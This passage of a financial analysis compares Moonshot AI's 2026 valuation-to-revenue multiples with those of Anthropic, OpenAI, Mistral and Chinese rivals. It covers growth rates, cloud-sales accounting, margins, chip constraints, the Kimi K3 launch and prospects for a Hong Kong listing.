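Such growth is possible for an AI lab. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose more than twentyfold between March 2025 and April 2026, from about $1.4 billion to over $30 billion. But JPMorgan doubted that Chinese labs could easily repeat Anthropic's earlier rise to $5 billion, because Anthropic faced less direct competition then.

An investor who planned to sell soon after a listing needed much less revenue. For a 50% gain within two years, assuming 10% dilution, Moonshot would have to be worth about $33 billion. At 50 times revenue, close to MiniMax's multiple after its fall in June, that would take about $670 million in annualized revenue, a little over three times April's pace. At the 100 times revenue that investors paid in May, about $330 million would be enough.

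## How does 100 times revenue compare with Western AI labs?

In May 2026, investors valued Moonshot at about 100 times its annualized revenue and Anthropic at about 21 times. Much of that gap probably comes from Moonshot's smaller size, since the American labs' multiples seem to have been about as high or higher when they were that small.

### Prices in 2026

Anthropic raised $65 billion at the end of May at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) reported annualized revenue of more than $47 billion. OpenAI had closed a round two months earlier at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, so its valuation was about 36 times its revenue.

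Mistral, based in Paris, is Moonshot's closest Western counterpart because it also publishes open-weight models and has a similar valuation. In February 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said annualized revenue was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. Its latest valuation at that point was €11.7 billion (about $13.8 billion), from a funding round in September 2025, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). That is about 34 times revenue, but the valuation is five months older than the revenue figure, and investors would probably have paid more by February.

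Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a higher post-money valuation of more than €21 billion, or about $25 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* reports that Mensch expected annualized revenue to pass $1 billion during the year. Mistral's multiple was about 25 if its revenue had already reached $1 billion by September, or about 41 if it was still at $600 million.

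Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. At that day's close, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The fully diluted figure includes shares not yet issued, such as those from staff options and convertible notes. Private rounds normally use this count, so $1.8 trillion is the better comparison with $965 billion. The same article reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion and had told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion.

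| Lab | Date of price | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | May 2026 | $20 billion | $200 million | 100 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Mistral | September 2026 | $25 billion | $600 million to $1 billion (assumed) | 25 to 41 |
| OpenAI | October 2026 (sought) | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
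| Anthropic | November 2026 | $1.8 trillion | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | 27 |

The Western multiples are all between about 20 and 40, although the companies' revenues range from under $1 billion to almost $70 billion. Moonshot's multiple is at least twice as high as any of them.

The ratio of valuation to revenue means very little for a lab that has barely begun to sell. A company valued at $10 billion with annualized revenue of $1 million has a multiple of 10,000, and one new customer paying $1 million a year would halve it. Moonshot's estimated multiple of 480 in December 2025 was nearly as uninformative.

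### At the same size

The American labs were Moonshot's size two or three years earlier. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $87 million in January 2024, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The press reported a valuation of about $18 billion at the time, roughly 200 times revenue.

OpenAI's multiple is harder to estimate. The company launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and reached $1 billion in revenue within a year, so it probably passed $100 million and then $300 million in annualized revenue during the first half of 2023. Press reports that spring put its valuation at just under $30 billion. At a valuation of $28 billion, the multiple was 280 at $100 million in annualized revenue and 93 at $300 million.

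Mistral was also about this size when it raised money in September 2025. Its annualized revenue grew from $20 million to $400 million in the twelve months to February 2026. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, then seven months into that year it was:

$20 million × 20^(7/12) ≈ $115 million

Mistral's $13.8 billion valuation was about 120 times its estimated revenue. The estimate is rough because Mistral may have signed several of its large customers at once. If its annualized revenue had reached $200 million by September, the multiple would have been 69.

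| Lab | Date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | spring 2023 | about $28 billion | $100 million to $300 million | 93 to 280 |
| Anthropic | early 2024 | about $18 billion | about $87 million | about 200 |
| Mistral | September 2025 | $13.8 billion | about $115 million (estimate) | about 120 |
| Moonshot | March 2026 (sought) | $18 billion | just over $100 million | about 180 |
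| Moonshot | May 2026 | $20 billion | just over $200 million | about 100 |

Moonshot's valuation does not look high compared with those of these labs. Anthropic was valued at $18 billion at the start of 2024, and by the end of the year its annualized revenue had grown more than elevenfold to $1 billion, which made that valuation 18 times revenue. Moonshot's $20 billion valuation would be the same multiple if its revenue grew less than sixfold, to about $1.1 billion.

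But OpenAI and Anthropic are the two most successful labs. An investor in 2023 could not have known they would be, and would also have considered labs that later closed or sold cheaply. If half the labs priced at 200 times revenue had failed, paying that price would have been riskier than Anthropic's history suggests.

The market has also become more crowded. In early 2024, Anthropic had one much larger rival. In May 2026, Moonshot competed with a company whose revenue was about 235 times its own, as well as with OpenAI, Google and several Chinese labs that sold similar models. Investors who paid 100 times revenue for Moonshot paid a lower multiple than Anthropic's early backers, but for a company with less room to grow.

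### Growth and the falling multiple

High multiples are usually justified by fast growth, and Moonshot was growing fast. The next table compares each lab's growth before its funding round with the multiple that investors paid. For Anthropic, it uses the $14 billion figure for February 2026 from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. For OpenAI, it starts from the company's statement that it was earning $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024.

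| Lab | Growth in annualized revenue | Time to double | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $100 million to $200 million, March to April 2026 | about 2 months | 100 |
| Anthropic | $14 billion to $47 billion, February to May 2026 | under 2 months | 21 |
| Mistral | $20 million to $400 million, February 2025 to February 2026 | about 3 months | 34 |
| OpenAI | $4 billion to $24 billion, end of 2024 to March 2026 | about 6 months | 36 |

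Recent growth cannot explain why Moonshot's multiple was higher than Anthropic's, because Anthropic was growing slightly faster. It also does not explain why OpenAI's multiple was higher than Anthropic's, though the two-month gap between their rounds matters in that comparison. At the end of March, Anthropic had not yet announced the $30 billion it reported in early April.

Investors also have to judge how long the growth can last. Doubling five more times would bring Moonshot's revenue to $6.4 billion a year, about a seventh of what Anthropic already had in May. The same growth would bring Anthropic's to $1.5 trillion, more than any company now sells in a year. A small company can plausibly double more times, so investors can pay more for each dollar of its current sales.

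PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. That is seven to ten times its annualized revenue in May 2026. Moonshot's sales would have to rise 37.5-fold for its investors to triple their money in five years, assuming 20% dilution and a final valuation of ten times revenue. The two calculations use different assumptions about returns and margins, but these don't fully explain such a large gap in required growth.

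Moonshot's growth was unusual for its size compared with that of Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells mainly to businesses. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* puts Cohere's annualized revenue at $240 million, up 287% in a year, a rate at which revenue doubles about every six months. Two labs with almost the same revenue could therefore deserve very different valuations because of their growth, which a comparison based on revenue alone would miss.

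Growth this fast also makes the multiple itself unstable. A funding round sets the price once, while revenue keeps moving. With the price held at $20 billion, Moonshot's multiple fell by two-thirds in about three and a half months:

| Annualized revenue | When Moonshot reached it | Multiple at $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | early March 2026 | 200 |
| $200 million | April | 100 |
| $300 million | by mid-June | 67 |

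When revenue doubles in eight weeks and the valuation stays fixed, the revenue multiple falls by about 8% a week. Moonshot's multiple was about 180 when the company set its price in March, 100 when the news came out in May and 67 when the deal closed in late June.

Anthropic's multiple fell in the same way a year earlier. In early 2025 it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.4 billion, which was 44 times its annualized revenue of about $1.4 billion. Annualized revenue reached $2 billion at the end of March and $3 billion at the end of May, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. At the same valuation, the multiple fell to 31 and then 20. Moonshot's March multiple was nine times Anthropic's multiple in late May 2025. Using the revenue at the time of each company's deal, March 2025 for Anthropic and April 2026 for Moonshot, Moonshot's multiple was a little over twice Anthropic's.

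One remedy is to divide the valuation by expected revenue. OpenAI raised money in October 2024 at a $157 billion valuation, when it was making about $300 million a month and projected $11.6 billion for the following year, according to Fortune (2024). The valuation was 44 times annualized revenue but only about 13.5 times projected revenue. By May 2025, OpenAI expected more than $12 billion for the year, above its earlier projection. To match the 13.5 multiple at a $20 billion valuation, Moonshot would need about $1.5 billion in revenue the following year, more than seven times its annualized revenue in April. Moonshot has not published a forecast to compare with this figure.

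### Sales through cloud partners

Many businesses buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic uses gross accounting, so if a customer spends $100 this way, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the fee as an expense. Under net accounting, it would record only what it receives.

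OpenAI uses the net method for some of these sales. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reports that when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, OpenAI counts only its 20% cut. OpenAI also gives Microsoft 20% of its other revenue, but it reports that revenue gross, before the deduction.

Both methods can be correct. The choice depends on whether the lab is the principal in the sale or an agent for someone else. A principal controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business could reach different answers, depending on their contracts and what they argued to the regulator (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

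Net accounting would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%, a person familiar with its finances told Axios, which would raise its multiple only slightly. Figures for 2025 support that estimate. Cloud partners brought in $2.16 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue and received about $351 million in fees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Subtracting those fees reduces revenue by just under 8%.

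Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports from the listing document that the fees Anthropic paid to these and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. That increase is about 17% of $16.3 billion in revenue, well above the range given to Axios. Subtracting 17% from the $47 billion in May leaves about $39 billion, which raises Anthropic's multiple from 21 to 25.

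The cloud sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Without them, its annualized revenue in May would have been about $24 billion, and its multiple about 40. That is still far below Moonshot's 100, so accounting can explain only a small part of the gap.

Moonshot's April figure probably included few sales of this kind, because Moonshot charged API customers directly. The difference could become important with K3. If Moonshot gets the 30% share it wants from large hosts, it would count $30 of every $100 a customer spends as revenue, while Anthropic would count the full $100 from a similar customer.

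### Do the labs' revenue figures hold up?

OpenAI and Anthropic each had a reason to make their sales look good before a stock market listing. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, claimed in a memo that Anthropic's treatment of cloud sales inflated its annualized revenue. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, that neither company's figures would survive an audit by a major accounting firm.

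Anthropic's reported revenue has since matched its claims closely. Its annualized revenue topped $65 billion in August, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). For the whole third quarter, July to September, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* relays. Four such quarters come to:

$16.96 billion × 4 = $67.8 billion

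August is the middle of the quarter, so a growing company's pace that month should be close to the quarter's average, and Anthropic's was. Second-quarter revenue also fits, because $11.56 billion works out to about $46 billion a year, close to the $47 billion that Anthropic announced in May. The dispute over gross accounting remains, but Anthropic used the same method in its listing document, so Rolfes's criticism of the figure's size looks too strong.

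OpenAI's $2 billion a month in March is also consistent with its quarterly revenue, which OODA Loop reported as $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, or about $1.9 billion and $2.2 billion a month. A later figure is harder to reconcile with those results. In August, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion, but four times its second-quarter revenue is only $26.8 billion. Sales would have had to rise by about half in three months, after growing 18% the quarter before. OpenAI did tell investors that growth had sped up. The August figure may also include something that quarterly revenue leaves out, and Fortune cautioned that the two labs may not calculate annualized revenue in the same way.

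If OpenAI's October figure has the same problem, the multiple of 25 in the first table is too low. The March multiple of 36 is more reliable.

### What a dollar of revenue is worth

Moonshot's customers resemble Anthropic's more than OpenAI's. The API brought in more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue by June, and about 85% of Anthropic's came from businesses, according to InterCapital. OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers in March, and businesses brought in a little over 40% of its revenue. Business customers can increase their use for years without a new sale, so the 21 times revenue that investors paid for Anthropic is a better comparison for Moonshot than OpenAI's 36 times.

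Anthropic can also show that its customers stay and spend more. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over the past year. Moonshot has published no similar figures. A few large customers with prepaid commitments could account for much of its growth, and losing one would immediately lower its annualized revenue.

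The labs also keep different shares of their revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its May valuation was therefore 24 to 31 times what it kept. If Moonshot's gross margin was 20% to 40%, as guessed earlier, its $20 billion valuation was 250 to 500 times its gross profit. On this measure, Moonshot was at least eight and perhaps twenty times as expensive as Anthropic.

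That guess could be badly wrong. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, roughly half of the 85% that Tom's Hardware later reported from the listing document for the half-year. If outsiders were too pessimistic about Moonshot by as much, its margin could be as high as about 80%, which would make its price about 125 times gross profit. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if its gross margin were below 35%, and most of the range for Moonshot is below that level.

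### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of the money behind the American valuations comes with conditions. Amazon accounted for $50 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI described as "committed capital", but $35 billion of Amazon's part depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence by the end of 2028, according to The Stack's *OpenAI*. Without that $35 billion, OpenAI's post-money valuation would fall from $852 billion to $817 billion, and its multiple from 36 to 34.

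Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. Amazon and Google have also committed further money that depends on conditions or performance targets.

A harder problem is that several investors sell computing to the labs they invest in. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab then spends $5 billion on the cloud company's servers. If the cloud company makes $2 billion in profit from that spending, it has paid a net $3 billion for its shares in the lab, so it can accept a higher share price than an investor who earns nothing from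 the lab's spending.

This could have raised the American multiples, in which case ordinary investors would have paid even less than 21 times revenue for Anthropic. But financial firms led that round, and Anthropic's price held up on the stock market. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that the shares rose 17% on their first day and that about half of the institutions that applied for shares received none.

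Moonshot's lead investor, Long-Z, is the investment fund of Meituan, a food delivery company, so it had less to gain from Moonshot's spending on computing than a cloud provider would. Other Moonshot backers, including Alibaba and China Mobile, do sell cloud services, and the terms of their investments are not public.

### Chip limits and a smaller pool of investors

Moonshot also faced limits that its American rivals did not, because US export controls keep the best chips from it. Anthropic also had less computing capacity than its customers wanted, but it could buy more. In the weeks before its May funding round, it signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts and with Google and the chip company Broadcom for another five. Moonshot's limited access to chips is a reason to pay less for its growth, since it earns nothing from demand it cannot serve.

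Moonshot also has a different pool of investors. Beijing was restricting American investment in its leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants a $30bn valuation six months after being worth $4bn* (2026). To prepare for a Hong Kong listing, Moonshot was taking apart the offshore structure through which foreigners had held their stakes, and it planned a joint venture so that US dollar funds could still invest.

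Fewer American bidders should mean a lower price, but the shortage of Chinese labs to invest in raises it, and most Chinese investors cannot easily buy into OpenAI or Anthropic instead. If the shortage had the stronger effect, the multiple of 100 times revenue partly reflects investors' lack of alternatives. The high multiples of Moonshot's listed Chinese rivals suggest that it does. Mistral may benefit from something similar, because European governments and companies want a supplier of their own. The European Commission's technology fund, for example, co-led Mistral's 2026 funding round.

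### Dear for its sales, cheap for its models?

In June, when Moonshot was seeking a $30 billion valuation, The Next Web called its price "frothy by any standard". The Next Web calculated a multiple of 150 times revenue, using April's annualized figure of $200 million. By mid-June annualized revenue had passed $300 million, so the multiple was closer to 100. That is still about four times the 20 to 30 that investors have paid for Anthropic since May 2026, and Anthropic had proven margins and was growing as fast.

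The investors who valued Moonshot at $20 billion in May evidently disagreed. The company's models support their case better than its sales do. At $20 billion, Moonshot was valued at about 2% as much as Anthropic. Its K2.5 model had come close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at fixing software bugs. K3, released in July, brought Chinese AI close to Anthropic's Fable model, according to a Fortune headline. If Moonshot could build models that good with so much less money, 2% of Anthropic's valuation looks low.

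Test scores are a poor guide to what a lab is worth, though. Anthropic had about 235 times Moonshot's revenue in spring 2026 with models that were only somewhat better on most tests, which suggests that businesses pay much more for slightly better models, or for trust, sales staff and reliable service. Anthropic also claims that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. If it did, it is unclear how much of its standing Moonshot could keep without them.

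Moonshot's prices also make it harder to earn enough revenue to justify its valuation. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, while Fable costs $50, so Moonshot earns less than a third as much for the same amount of text. Chinese competitors charge even less. According to Fortune, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 costs $0.87. Moonshot has to keep its models good enough that customers will pay several times what DeepSeek charges.

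## Did later sales bear out the price?

Moonshot's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in August 2026, about three months after news of the $20 billion valuation. The May price was 20 times that revenue, rather than 100 times the earlier $200 million. But most of the revenue increase came after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and that model was not yet on sale when investors agreed to the price in May.

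### From $200 million to $1 billion

The table shows how fast annualized revenue grew between reported figures. It dates the four figures to March 1, April 30, mid-June and the second half of August. The mid-June date follows TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*

| Period | Annualized revenue | Growth per month | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to April | $100 million to $200 million | 41% | 2 months |
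| May to mid-June | $200 million to $300 million | 30% | about 2.6 months |
| Mid-June to August | $300 million to $1 billion | 60% to 81% | 5 to 6 weeks |
| August to December (forecast) | $1 billion to $2 billion | 16% to 19% | 4 to 4.5 months |

Moonshot's growth had slowed before K3's release, but only in percentage terms. The company added $100 million in annualized revenue in the two months to the end of April and another $100 million in the next six or seven weeks. Revenue jumped only after K3's release.

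The August figure and the December forecast have the same weakness as the $200 million figure. Moonshot gave them to investors while raising money, and people familiar with the matter passed them on, NDTV Profit reported. In early October, Bloomberg still put current annualized revenue at $1 billion. Either growth had stalled or Bloomberg's sources were repeating August's number. No newer figure had come out by early December. If revenue was still $1 billion at the start of October, it would have to grow about 26% a month to reach $2 billion by the end of the year.

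### What K3 changed

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.5. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places it just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. It beat both models on some benchmarks, including a ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that visitors see, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the American models, but customers could now give Kimi some of the difficult programming work they had been paying Anthropic to do.

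Moonshot also charged much more for K3 than for K2.6. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI computing, K3 costs $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output. K2.6 cost $0.95 and $4. Leaving cached input aside, an API customer who switched from K2.6 to K3 and used the same number of tokens would pay more than three times as much.

The API brought in about 70% of revenue, or $210 million of June's $300 million. If every existing API customer had switched to the more expensive model and kept their usage the same, that $210 million would have become $660 million to $790 million, most of the way to $1 billion. Many customers surely kept a cheaper model for simple jobs, so new customers and heavier use must have contributed too. But the more than threefold rise in revenue doesn't mean that usage of Kimi also tripled.

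Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* lists the same monthly subscription prices as before K3, so subscription revenue could grow only if more people subscribed or subscribers moved to a more expensive plan.

In late July, a person familiar with the matter said daily sales had risen at least sixfold since K3's release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. Starting from June's pace, that would be:

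$300 million ÷ 365 × 6 ≈ $4.9 million a day, or $1.8 billion a year

August's figure was only a little over half that. Initial demand may have faded, or the sixfold claim may include annual subscriptions in full on the day customers paid. Or sales may have been unusually low just before the release because customers were waiting for the new model.

Moonshot also turned some buyers away when it paused new subscriptions on July 19, promising to reopen them in batches as it added servers. K3 needs a lot of computing for each dollar it earns. By NVIDIA's count, it uses about 3.25 times as many parameters per token as K2.5. K3's output price is 3.75 times K2.6's, so if K2.6 uses as many parameters as K2.5, Moonshot earned only about 15% more from the same amount of computing. To reach 3.3 times its June sales, it would then have needed nearly three times the computing.

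Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had arranged to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, according to TMTPost. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, they would cost $350 million a year, about a third of $1 billion in sales, though Moonshot also needs chips for training.

The shortage continued into October. After releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot apologized for slowing down users' requests and using up their quotas unnecessarily, according to CNA's *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues*. The model had been calling sub-agents for tasks that didn't require them. Moonshot reduced those calls and restored up to a week of subscribers' usage.

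### How much of the growth depended on K3?

If annualized revenue had kept growing at the rate of May and early June, it would have reached $510 million to $590 million in the second half of August. On that assumption, K3 added $410 million to $490 million, a little less than half of the $1 billion.

Moonshot's rivals also grew very fast that summer. MiniMax's annualized revenue rose from at least $300 million in late May to $800 million in August. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, passed $1 billion in July and reached $1.6 billion in August, its first full month competing with K3.

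In the two trading days after K3's release, Zhipu's shares lost 42% of their value and MiniMax's lost 25%, which suggests that investors expected K3 to take customers from both companies. Instead, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all sold far more than before, so growing demand for Chinese models in general seems to have raised sales at all three. The comparison is imperfect because Zhipu had released its own new model, GLM-5.2, a month before K3.

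The best evidence for the May price is an estimate that Moonshot might have had about $550 million in annualized revenue by late August even without K3. The $20 billion valuation would have been about 36 times that. But the estimate assumes that sales would have kept growing quickly while Moonshot sold an aging model against newer ones.

### What the May investors gained

The next round, for which Moonshot was seeking a $30 billion pre-money valuation in June, brought in $3.5 billion, far more than the $1 billion to $2 billion that the company had first wanted. Reports put the valuation at either $31.5 billion or $35 billion, and both can be right:

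$31.5 billion + $3.5 billion = $35 billion

Headlines on June 30 reports of the May round's closing already put Moonshot's valuation at $31.5 billion, more than two weeks before K3 came out. That figure could have included $1.5 billion of new money on top of a $30 billion pre-money valuation, in which case the pre-money valuation rose by 5% between June and the end of July. Either way, K3 seems to have increased the amount investors put in much more than it increased the valuation.

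The larger increase in valuation came next. On July 22, six days after K3's release, TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) reported that the company would seek a $50 billion valuation, not counting the new money. By early October, Moonshot had closed the round at about $50 billion.

| Date | Valuation | Latest annualized revenue | Multiple |
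|---|---|---|---|
| May | $20 billion | $200 million (April) | 100 |
| End of June | $31.5 billion | $300 million (June) | 105 |
| End of July | $35 billion | $300 million (June) | 117 |
| Early October | $50 billion | $1 billion (August) | 50 |
| December, at October's price | $50 billion | $2 billion (forecast) | 25 |

The May investors did not make two and a half times their money, because each round added new shares. Their $2 billion stake was worth $3.15 billion at the summer round's price:

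$2 billion × ($31.5 billion ÷ $20 billion) = $3.15 billion

If the $50 billion was again a pre-money valuation, the stake rose to $4.5 billion in October:

$3.15 billion × ($50 billion ÷ $35 billion) = $4.5 billion

So nearly half of the $2.5 billion gain, $1.15 billion, came at a price Moonshot had reached before K3 was on sale. Revenue had grown 50% since April and the share price about 58%, so investors were paying roughly the same multiple of revenue as in May. They may also have been paying for K3 in advance, since Moonshot must have been working on it by then and could have shown them early results.

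The rest of the gain depended on K3's success. In May, investors had evidence that Moonshot could make one popular model and sell access to it. They were betting that it could do so again, and it did. The investment has been good so far, but that doesn't show that $200 million in annualized revenue was worth $20 billion, because April revenue would have been the same if K3 had been late or mediocre.

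Moonshot's October price also looks high compared with Zhipu's. In September, the stock market valued Zhipu at nearly $50 billion, about 31 times its August revenue. Investors paid about 60% more for each dollar of Moonshot's sales than of Zhipu's. At Zhipu's multiple, Moonshot would have been worth about $31 billion, still well above the May price.

### What happens when a model gets old

Moonshot's biggest revenue increases followed K2.5 and K3, which came out six months apart. The next increase may take longer. K4, the next major model, could slip to around mid-2027, according to a person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot rents much of its training capacity abroad, and a US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing that Chinese companies use in overseas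 data centers. Moonshot expects that if it lost that capacity entirely, its major releases would be a year or more apart.

The same report says American labs' efforts to block distillation have also slowed Moonshot. The company is looking for more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

Moonshot faces a cheaper competitor before it releases K4. MiniMax released M4 on December 3 and said it matched the best Chinese and open models on most tasks. M4 costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), so its output is almost 80% cheaper than K3's. If customers agree with MiniMax about M4's quality, Moonshot will have to cut its prices or lose some of its API sales.

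Some of Moonshot's newer business may be harder to lose. It has formed a team of engineers to help companies such as AsiaInfo and Kingsoft Cloud deploy its models, and it wants a share of what other hosts earn from K3. A company that has built its systems around Kimi has more reason to stay than a programmer who can pick another model from a menu.

The TMTPost essay proposes a stricter test than growth: whether the cash from one model can pay for most of the next. K3's sales were not yet enough to meet it. Moonshot has to pay for training months before a model earns anything, and it sought another funding round almost as soon as it had raised $3.5 billion.

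### The Hong Kong listing and the data investigation

Moonshot was already preparing to list before K3. It judged the time right once annualized revenue reached $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), and in July it asked shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially at the start of September. Moonshot first hoped to list as early as 2026, but by October it was aiming for the first quarter of 2027 and considering raising up to $5 billion.

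Moonshot had not published a prospectus by early December. When it does, the revenue in its accounts will be much smaller than the annualized figures. If it took in about $80 million in the first half of 2026 and sold at a pace of $1 billion a year from K3's release onward, its 2026 revenue would be about $550 million. Even if annualized revenue climbed steadily from $1 billion at the end of August to $2 billion at the end of December, the total would be only about $700 million, and a $50 billion valuation would be about 70 times that.

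The data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek could complicate the listing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is investigating because of Anthropic's claim about relayed requests, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator sent officials to both companies' offices to interview executives and staff. Beijing fears that military, police and corporate information may have reached the US, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*.

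The regulator has not announced a result. Moonshot still closed its last private round at the $50 billion valuation it had sought in July, so those investors either were not very worried about the investigation or had committed before it began. A finding against the company could be more serious for the listing, which needs Beijing's approval, and for sales to Chinese businesses.

The stock market has become a bigger problem for the price. By late November, Zhipu's shares had fallen more than 85% from their June peak and MiniMax's had dropped below their issue price, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*. It also cites a Financial Times report that China's securities regulator had informally told banks to pause new listings. Moonshot was still targeting the first quarter for its share sale, but wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* reports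 that some investors expect the turmoil to delay it or lower the company's valuation.

MiniMax's shares jumped after M4's release and stood at HK$168 at midday on December 4, according to The Standard's *MiniMax jumps fourfold on 'most intelligent model', M4 debut*. If its share count has changed little since June, the company was worth about $6.8 billion, or 8.5 times its August revenue. Zhipu's value at its June peak is less certain, but even if it was $150 billion, well above its late-May level, an 85% fall would leave about $22 billion, or 14 times its August revenue.

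At those multiples, Moonshot would be worth $8.5 billion to $14 billion on $1 billion of annualized revenue, and $17 billion to $28 billion if it reached its $2 billion forecast. The shares issued in the summer round alone mean that the May investors need a valuation of at least $22 billion to break even. Moonshot could therefore reach its forecast, ten times its annualized revenue in April, and still list at a price that leaves them with a loss.
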